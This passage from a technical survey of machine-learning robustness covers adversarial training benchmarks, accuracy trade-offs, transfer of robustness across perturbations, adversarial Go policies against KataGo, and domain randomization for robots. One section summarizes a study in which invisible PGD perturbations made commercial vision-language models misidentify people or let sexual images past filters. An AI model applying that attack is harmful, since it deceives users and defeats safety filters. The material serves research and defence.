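An attacked image can count as an error for two reasons: the network already had the clean image wrong, or it had the image right but a small change flips the answer. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the first group was 12.7% of images and the second about 41.5%. TRADES, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has a separate term for each:

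$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's class probabilities move under attack, regardless of the correct label. A larger $\beta$ penalizes that movement more heavily.

Suppose network A gives "cat" a probability of 90% on a clean cat picture and 60% under attack, with "dog" as the only alternative. Network B gives 70% and 65%. A has the lower loss at $\beta=1$ (0.33 against 0.36), but B has the lower loss at $\beta=5$ (0.38 against 1.24). A large $\beta$ therefore favors less confident networks. Salvatore and colleagues observed this lower confidence in practice on CIFAR-10, where robust networks were typically 60% to 70% confident in their correct answers, while ordinary ones were often at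 least 95% confident.

### How far robust accuracy has come

Networks without adversarial training have almost no resistance to worst-case inputs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) attacked VGG16, an older image network, on ImageNet at four perturbation budgets. The network's accuracy fell from 71.6% on clean images to 16.7% at the smallest budget and 0% at the two largest.

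Most researchers now compare networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed all 186 adversarially trained networks listed there. The newest dated from 2024, so the best RobustBench results were two years old in mid-2026. The two top-ranked networks use MeanSparse, a step added after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features.

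The largest training study on CIFAR-10 is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). For ImageNet, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) and *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) report earlier results for Swin-B, a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another).

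| Test and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Size or training effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% (20-step PGD) | 7 attack steps per image |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network, 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 79 million weights |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, largest network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 500 million training samples, over 10²¹ operations |
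| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Same architecture as the row above, plus the added step |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-B, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* | 74.36% | 38.61% | 10 passes through the data, 5 attack steps |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-B from the EasyRobust toolkit, in *A Light Recipe* | 75.05% | 47.42% | About 88 million weights |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse with Swin-L, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% | About 197 million weights |

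The first robust accuracy in the table was measured against 20-step PGD and the rest against AutoAttack, which is usually harsher, so the table slightly understates the progress since 2017. The two Swin-B results share an architecture and a year but differ by almost nine points, so the training recipe matters a great deal. Architecture matters too, as *EasyRobust* (2025) lists a robust accuracy of only 23.08% for VGG13, an early network, in the toolkit's own ImageNet results.

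Much of the rise on CIFAR-10 came with larger networks and more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so recent projects add millions of synthetic ones from image generators. Mid-sized networks are still far behind. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives a rival 2026 method's accuracy on WideResNet-34-10, a common mid-sized network, as 84% to 86% on clean images and 48% to 50% under the strongest attack.

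Bartoldson and colleagues measured how loss falls with scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted this formula:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. For good images, it was most efficient to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. The 2023 record holder had 267 million weights and too little data for its size. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights beat it by about one point.

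The formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times more than the study's largest run. This is a long extrapolation and assumes the training methods of 2024, so a better algorithm could reduce the compute needed.

To investigate the ceiling, three of the researchers and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked images that had defeated the team's best network. They could not reliably recognize the original object in 727 of them, and people also assigned some of these to the wrong class. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three labelers from the same team are a small sample, but the result suggests that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes the right answer on these tiny images, and that part of the remaining error is therefore a fault in the test.

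### Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Papers usually compare robust networks with one another, but Bunzel compared each robust network's clean accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture.

| Test and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
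| CIFAR-10, total change of length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points |

These losses are approximate. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, although all the ImageNet comparisons use the same architecture. The true losses may be larger because the ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe and some of the robust CIFAR networks had extra data. *A Light Recipe* offers a better-controlled comparison. It trained the same three transformers with and without worst-case inputs, and training with them lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points.

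Training against a stronger attack can lower accuracy on clean inputs much more than it raises accuracy under attack. When ReBAT training switched to a stronger attack partway through, clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy against AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

The theoretical case for a necessary trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues. In a simplified version of their example, one reliable clue gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the attacker can't flip it. Another 1,000 weak clues each lean toward the right answer by an average of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. Added together, the weak clues give the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each clue by 0.2 makes them all lean the wrong way, and a classifier that depends on them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Any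 classifier that withstands the attack has to rely on the reliable clue, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

The trade-off is unavoidable in this example, but whether it is also unavoidable for photographs is an empirical question. People recognize most attacked images, so the clues that survive an attack must be enough to identify most photographs. If a perturbation never changes the right answer, a perfect classifier would be both accurate and robust. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial examples so that the true labels have none, which makes every adversarial example a mistake by the classifier.

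Adversarial training can even raise accuracy on clean inputs. *RobustART* (2021) reports this for transformers trained on ImageNet with very small perturbations of at most 0.5/255, but the same training lowered the clean accuracy of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a large network's clean error from 1.14% to about 0.78%, because the attacked images kept it from overfitting.

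Better resources and methods have also raised clean and robust accuracy together over time. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. There is still a trade-off between the two for a given network, dataset and budget. When the budget is large enough to change the right answer, some loss is unavoidable by definition, because the classifier has to keep its old answer for a picture that now shows something else.

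### Do small pixel budgets match a real threat?

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which it matters that the changes to an image are invisible. For years, critics had asked why an attacker would bother with invisible changes when a sticker on a road sign might work as well. But people who ask a vision-language model about an image often see the image themselves. If a picture of one person looks normal to the user but the model takes it for someone else, the model's confident answer misleads the user without any visible sign of tampering.

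Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary PGD against publicly available image models, then gave the altered pictures to commercial systems whose weights they could not access, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In hundreds of attempts to change a person's apparent identity or get sexual images past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. An attacker could also test several versions in private and publish only one that works.

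This attacker is weaker than the one in RobustBench's tests, who has the network's weights. Against seven-step PGD, the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% when the attack used the network's own weights, 64.2% when it used those of a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it used those of a copy without adversarial training. RobustBench scores may therefore be too pessimistic for a system whose weights are secret.

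In another respect, the scores are too optimistic, because real attackers don't have to respect a limit on each pixel. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes attacks that can lower a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10% by shifting an image's hue and saturation while keeping its brightness. Muthukumar and colleagues show a photograph of a rose hip that stays recognizable when noise, motion blur or stronger color changes some of its pixel values by 240/255, but turns into a different class under another change of the same size. No single pixel limit can allow the first three changes and exclude the last, so they propose measuring how far a change moves an image toward training images of other classes.

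A network that passes a robustness test at a small perturbation budget also doesn't necessarily categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found this in adversarially trained ImageNet networks, including 17 independent ones from RobustBench.

The protection also may not extend far beyond the training budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it classified 89.3% correctly under their strongest attack at that budget. Its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks slightly exceeded that budget.

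## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

Robustness usually carries over to perturbations that affect a model in much the same way as those used in training, and far less to others. Training against one perturbation can make a model more vulnerable to another. The basic experiment is to train a model on one kind of perturbation, test it on a different kind, and compare its results with those of a model trained without perturbations.

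### Distorted photographs

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs in 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, using one kind of distortion for each network. Each network did much better than human observers on the distortion it was trained on, though the observers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The training sometimes slightly improved performance on other distortions and sometimes worsened it.

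The clearest failure of robustness to carry over involved two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. They look similar to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on every distortion except one of these two. These networks did well on all eight distortions they were trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Chance is about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scores above 70%.

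A year later, AugMix seemed to do better on ImageNet-C corruptions held out from its training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that part of such gains came from training augmentations that resembled the test corruptions. AugMix blends shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks like motion blur, so the network trains on similar images even when motion blur itself is left out.

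They measured resemblance by what an alteration does to a network's features:

1. Take a network trained without special augmentation, and record the values in its last hidden layer for a fixed set of images.
2. Apply one alteration to all the images and record the average change in those values. This list of changes describes the alteration.
3. Do the same for 100 random versions of a corruption, such as motion blur, and average the lists.
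4. Draw 100,000 random alterations from a training recipe and find the one whose list is closest to the corruption's.

The distance in step 4 is the minimal sample distance. If $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer for image $x$, and $t$ is an alteration, then:

$$v(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big],\qquad d=\min_{a}\,\big\lVert v(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[v(c)]\big\rVert$$

Here $a$ runs over the sampled training alterations and $c$ over the versions of the corruption.

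The formula uses the nearest alteration rather than the average of all of them because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, errors on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it. For example, if a corruption's list is (3, 4) and a recipe produces alterations at (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−6, 1), the formula uses the distance to (3, 3), which is 1, instead of the distance to the average, which is about 4.8.

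Across 512 training recipes tested on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, recipes that came closer to a corruption usually handled it better. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a recipe's distance from the corruption and its error was above 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

Mintun and colleagues then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 trained with only standard augmentation had about the same error rate on the new set (57.7%) as on ImageNet-C (58.1%).

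| Training recipe | Errors removed on ImageNet-C | Errors removed on the dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost almost all its average benefit on the new set of corruptions. The other recipes, which use more varied alterations, kept more than half of theirs. The benefit varied widely between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix, for example, reduced error by 31 points on one new corruption and only about 2 on another.

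*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in a newer type of network. The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but made little or no difference on noisy ones. Training on noise improved accuracy on noisy images but not on blurred ones. The study used only one type of blur and one type of noise, so it doesn't show whether training on Gaussian blur would help with other blurs, such as motion blur.

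### Different attack types and budgets

The same question applies to worst-case training, because there are several ways to limit a change to an image. Most of the robust accuracies in the previous section used an L∞ limit, which caps the change to each color value. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker under an L1 limit can alter a few pixels a lot.

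Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used these three limits and two other types of attack. Their JPEG attack alters the values that describe an image in JPEG compression, and their elastic attack bends the image. They trained ResNet-50 networks against each type at several strengths, then tested every network against 32 combinations of type and strength.

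Training against strong elastic attacks improved accuracy against those attacks but lowered it against all four other types. L2 training carried over better than L∞ training, with slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all other types. Kang and colleagues also showed that an uneven choice of attack strengths can make one type look more powerful than it is. They recommend testing each type over a range of strengths, from those that barely affect a network trained against that type to those that cause many errors or would confuse a person.

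Some kinds of robustness can exclude each other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this by adapting the example from Tsipras and colleagues, with its one reliable clue (here worth 1 or −1) and 1,000 weak ones that lean toward the right answer by 0.1 on average. Suppose the two classes are "cat" and "dog":

- An attacker who can change every clue by 0.2 can give a cat the weak clues of a dog, but can't flip the reliable clue.
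- An attacker with a total budget of 2 can give a dog the reliable clue of a cat, but can barely change the sum of the weak clues.

Both attacks produce an input with a cat's reliable clue and a dog's weak clues. No classifier can tell which animal the input started as, so the average error across the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always answering "cat".

Photographs contain many more clues than this, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for them. But in experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against several attack types usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each type alone. A network that is robust to two types separately may also fail when an attacker combines them. A small rotation together with small pixel changes caused more errors than either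 alone.

### Training against 21 attacks

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 attacks. Three use the L∞, L2 and L1 limits, and most of the others change the image in more recognizable ways, such as adding fog or snow. Seventeen of the attacks come from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a benchmark by Kang and others. Tests of this kind leave an attack out of training and then measure accuracy against it.

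Wang and colleagues first measured how training on one attack affects robustness to others. They took a CIFAR-10 network already trained against L∞ attacks, fine-tuned it on a single attack for three epochs, and recorded the change in accuracy against a range of attacks. Training on L1 attacks or on Gabor attacks, which add striped patterns, improved robustness to several other types. Training on the JPEG attack did the most harm, and training on an attack called "wood" also lowered robustness to many others. The effects were asymmetrical, since L∞ training improved robustness to L2 attacks but L2 training lowered accuracy against L∞ attacks.

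Three epochs is a short test. Training on one attack even lowered accuracy against that attack, perhaps because fine-tuning is unstable at first. Longer training or a different starting network might change which attacks improve or reduce robustness.

An attack that does harm when used alone may still be useful in a mixture. Wang and colleagues' method chooses one attack per training step, favoring attacks that have recently lowered the loss on both themselves and others when used in training. It raised average accuracy across all 21 attacks from 33.5% to 51.8% (with half the weight on the three L-type attacks), and clean accuracy from 82.9% to 85.3%. Picking attacks at random reached 51.4%, so nearly all the gain in average accuracy across attacks came from training on a variety of them rather than from the selection method.

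All 21 attacks were in training, so these figures show how many threats one network can handle, not how it would handle a new one. A further experiment, which added the attacks to training in groups of three, gives more evidence about transfer. Robustness to two of the groups improved clearly once they were in training, and robustness to one group barely depended on which others were included. Adding the edge, fog and texture attacks slightly lowered robustness to two other groups.

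### KataGo and the ring attack

In the board game Go, players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo. The main one gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. This works because KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe. This "cyclic" attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but human amateurs can easily beat the attacker.

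From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started some of its training games from hand-written positions with such rings. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 this seemed to have worked. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, reports that the new network, even without searching ahead, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

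The original attack was static, meaning that the attacker was fixed before KataGo's new training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used adaptive attacks, training new attackers against each defended network. KataGo's strength depends on how many "visits" it makes per move when searching possible continuations, and it is superhuman at about 64 visits or more.

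| Defended network | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attacker with a larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Final attacker from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
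| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attacker is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training, but the May 2024 network still lost more than half its games to the attacker with the oblong ring.

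Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defense, alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against. But a separately trained attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, used less than 5% as much computation as the defense and beat the final network in 81% of games. The defense did offer some protection, since this attacker's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

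One suspected cause was KataGo's convolutional design, which might make it evaluate groups of stones using local patterns that don't work for large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to play Go at a professional level, but it had the same weakness.

Go should be a favorable case for robustness because the attacker can make only legal moves and playing well need not conflict with resisting attack. The new rings of stones differ from the original in size, position and the stones inside them, but people find them no harder to handle. Training on earlier rings didn't reliably protect the networks against these small variations. The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, so later ones may defend better.

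### Does the model learn a signature or a general feature?

One explanation for these results is that a model learns the signature of a perturbation, such as the texture that a certain noise leaves on a picture, and how to read images that have it. Another is that the model learns a more general feature of the subject, such as a cat's outline, that survives many perturbations. Both predict good results on the perturbation used in training, but they differ elsewhere:

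| Test | Prediction if the model learned a signature | Prediction if it learned a general feature |
|---|---|---|
| A dissimilar perturbation of equal difficulty | Little or no gain | A clear gain |
| The same weakness in a new form, such as a new ring shape | Failure | Success |
| Removing similar perturbations from training, one at a time | The gain collapses when the last one goes | The gain shrinks slowly |
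| Comparing features of clean images and images with an untrained perturbation | No more alike than before training | More alike than before training |

KataGo lost to new rings, and Patch Gaussian's benefit nearly disappeared on dissimilar corruptions. Both results suggest that the models learned signatures of the perturbations they were trained on. AugMix kept 5.3 points of its 8.9-point benefit on dissimilar corruptions, which suggests that it also teaches something more general, so the answer may depend on the training recipe. Tramèr and Boneh's example shows that a feature can be reliable under one perturbation and useless under another, so there may be no feature that protects against all of them.

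Evidence from the networks' internal features is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that training on blur raised accuracy on blurred images by about ten points but hardly changed the similarity between a late layer's features for clean and blurred images. The training may have changed how the network uses its features more than the features themselves. Repeating the comparison on several layers, and with corruptions left out of training, would test this more directly.

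Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) found in *BIRD* that robustness can transfer to a network that was never trained on corrupted images. They trained a teacher network on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. A student network was then trained on clean images from a different dataset, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's pattern of similarities between images. In one test, the student's accuracy across clean and corrupted images rose from 52.0% to 57.4%.

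The student can't have learned a corruption's signature from its own images, so this result suggests that it learned a more general feature. However, Mintun and colleagues consider the four test corruptions too similar to ImageNet-C's main set to show transfer to something new. The four were speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and color saturation, the extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning.

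### Choosing held-out perturbations by family

A random split is a poor way to choose held-out perturbations, because a good score could come entirely from their resemblance to the training perturbations. If a developer picks three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at random for testing and trains on the other 12, then in 454 of the 455 possible choices, training includes at least one corruption from the same family as each test corruption. The exception is the choice of all three noise corruptions.

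A better test of whether robustness carries over is to exclude a whole family of perturbations from training, such as every kind of blur, and then test on that family. Training must also exclude alterations with a similar effect, such as blending shifted copies of an image, which blurs it. For tool-using agents, a developer might train on timeouts and other obvious failures, then test on tool results that are wrong but plausible.

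Family names such as "noise" and "blur" are only a rough guide to which perturbations behave alike. In Mintun and colleagues' measurements, frosted-glass blur behaved more like noise than blur, probably because it shuffles pixels. A developer can check the families by measuring how each perturbation changes a network's features, preferably in a network trained without any of them. The measure can miss similarities, though. One new kind of noise scored as dissimilar to ImageNet-C even though it works much like ImageNet-C's impulse noise.

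Developers who tune their method on perturbed data need one family for tuning and another for the final test. They can repeat the experiment with each family held out in turn, which for ImageNet-C means four training runs instead of one. Separate results for each family are more useful than an average, in which a large gain on noise can hide a loss on blur. Developers can then train the released model on all the families, but the held-out scores apply to the training method rather than to that exact model.

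Testing against a held-out set of recorded attacks is not enough to measure robustness to adversaries. After nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo beat every earlier attacker in the series, and only new attackers trained against the finished network revealed how vulnerable it still was.

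## Does training on simulated variation prepare a system for real changes in its data?

Simulated variation has prepared robots for the real world much better than it has prepared image classifiers for natural changes in photographs. A likely reason is that a robot's developers can list many of the things their simulator might get wrong, such as friction, mass and delay, and vary each one. Nobody can write such a list of how next year's photographs will differ from this year's.

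A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguish two kinds. In a synthetic shift, researchers modify images, for example by adding ImageNet-C's noise and fog. A natural shift involves only unmodified images, such as tissue slides from another hospital, animal photographs from a new camera or satellite pictures from later years. Researchers can repeat a synthetic shift at any strength, but in a natural shift many things change at once, and often nobody knows exactly which.

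### Domain randomization in robotics

Training on a real robot is slow and can damage it, so developers often train in a simulator, whose physics and pictures never quite match reality. Domain randomization varies the simulator widely so that the real world is likely to fall within the range seen in training:

1. List the simulator settings that may be wrong, such as friction, object mass, motor strength, delays, lighting and surface textures.
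2. Choose a range for each setting, usually around a value measured on the real robot.
3. At the start of each attempt, draw a random value for every setting.
4. Let the policy attempt the task, and update it to earn more reward on average over the draws.
5. Run the finished policy on the real robot.

If $\lambda$ is the list of settings, $P$ the distribution that the developer has picked and $R$ the total reward, training looks for:

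$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim P}\big[R(\pi_\theta,\lambda)\big]$$

This is average-case training, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy.

The method works for vision as well as movement. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters, according to a survey by He and Xu (2026), *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*

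A good score in simulation is weak evidence that a policy will work on a real robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization or sensor noise survived 95% of simulated runs at one difficulty level, while two policies trained with them survived 91% and 94%. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall.

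### Widening the range automatically

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a project at OpenAI, automated it. Their automatic domain randomization starts with a single simulated environment and widens the ranges as the policy succeeds:

1. Set both ends of every range to the value measured on the real robot.
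2. Train the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges.
3. In some runs, pick one setting and fix it at the top or bottom of its range, while drawing the others as usual.
4. Once there are enough runs for that end of the range, average the policy's scores.
5. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outward by one step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inward.
6. Repeat until training stops.

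By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (Earth's is about 9.8), and the cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 millimeters.

Akkaya and colleagues compared training methods on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

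| Training ranges | Mean successes in simulation (500 trials) | Mean successes on the real hand (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer and larger training run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two rows are comparable in training time and settings, but the hand-tuned ranges came from an earlier project, and both the robot and the simulator had changed since then. A policy from that project had averaged 18.8 successes on the old set-up but only 4.0 on the new one. Retuning the ranges by hand might therefore have narrowed the gap, though the wider automatic ranges made this unnecessary.

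On the Rubik's cube task, ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them. After training on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. These trials used sensors inside the cube to track its faces. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the scramble and got halfway in only two trials.

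The network that located the cube from camera images gives the clearest evidence that randomization helps. Without randomization, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With randomization, the error was 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to the particular hand and cube during a trial. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds each. Erasing the memory partway through a trial made the next flip slower again. When the researchers disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined. This partial recovery is resilience in the strict sense.

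Researchers still use automatic randomization. In *ADEPT* (2026), which trains robots to insert pegs, the randomization ranges widen when the success rate passes a threshold. *LUCID* (2026) gives each of many parallel simulations its own difficulty level, which rises after a success and falls after a failure.

### Why too wide a range makes a robot overcautious

Suppose a robot has to choose one walking speed and can't tell how slippery the floor is. At 2 meters per second it earns a reward of 2 on a dry floor, but it falls on a slippery one and earns −4. At 0.5 meters per second it earns 0.5 on both. If a share $p$ of the training floors are slippery, walking fast earns this much on average:

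$$2(1-p)-4p=2-6p$$

This drops below 0.5 once more than a quarter of the floors are slippery. Above that share, the best policy walks slowly even on dry floors. A robot with memory could test the floor with its first steps and then speed up if it is dry, so it would lose less.

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 meters per second with narrow training ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Sideways movement and turning hardly changed. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) also found that some randomization often helped but more could hurt, and that the best range depended on the task and the algorithm.

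*AffordSim* (2026) tested this on a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. The banana's starting position varied within a 10-centimeter window. The robot model Pi 0.5 succeeded in 10% of trials after training with no variation in position, 30% with a 10-centimeter range, 50% with 20 centimeters and 40% with 30 centimeters. Training somewhat beyond the expected range seems useful, but each setting had only ten trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% is one additional failure. The wider ranges also had more training examples, from 300 at 10 centimeters to 2,700 at 30.

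*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot as accurately as is practical and randomizing only what remains uncertain. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomization alone was not enough. Its developers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors.

Varying a setting can't make up for physics that the simulator leaves out or models badly. In one project that He and Xu review, a robot trained with randomization succeeded about 90% of the time on its easiest cloth task, but only 40% at folding cloth diagonally and 47% at hanging it up. Robots can also fail with rigid objects. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) raised a table by 6 millimeters, and a robot trained with domain randomization then lifted its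 object in only 36.7% of trials. A more flexible gripper increased this to 63.3% without further training.

Real data can supply some of what a simulator lacks. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a study in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved real-world performance by 38% on average. The gains leveled off unless the amount of real data also grew.

### Training against an adversary that pushes the robot

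Random draws rarely hit on the most damaging disturbance. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second policy, the adversary, to find it. The adversary applies forces to chosen points on a simulated robot, such as its feet, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. If $\mu$ is the robot's policy, $\nu$ the adversary's and $r_t$ the robot's reward at step $t$, the objective is:

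$$\max_\mu\,\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

The robot learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed robot, and the cycle repeats. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the adversary learned to push an already tilting pole further over.

Pinto and colleagues reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion. A robot that withstands well-chosen pushes should therefore also cope with the wrong friction or mass. They tested this by training policies with standard mass and friction, then changing those values. On the two tasks where they varied both, policies trained against adversarial pushes earned clearly more reward than ordinary ones under most combinations.

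The adversarially trained policies showed little sign of overcaution. Without any disturbance, the best of them scored 5,444 on a running task, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary policy. On a walking task, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418, and on the other three tasks they were about equal. Every test took place in simulation, so the experiment shows robustness to changed physics but not transfer to a real robot.

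The perturbation budget is the force available to the adversary. Pinto and colleagues warn that too large a budget makes learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot, which then learns nothing useful. Even with a reasonable limit, the adversary may learn faster than the robot and overwhelm it. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) tries to solve this problem by regulating the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work that found instability even in very simple control problems. The Rubik's cube project avoided training an adversary by generating its disturbances with random networks.

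He and Xu conclude that worst-case training is worth the lost performance only when developers don't know the target conditions and failure would have serious consequences.

### Effective robustness

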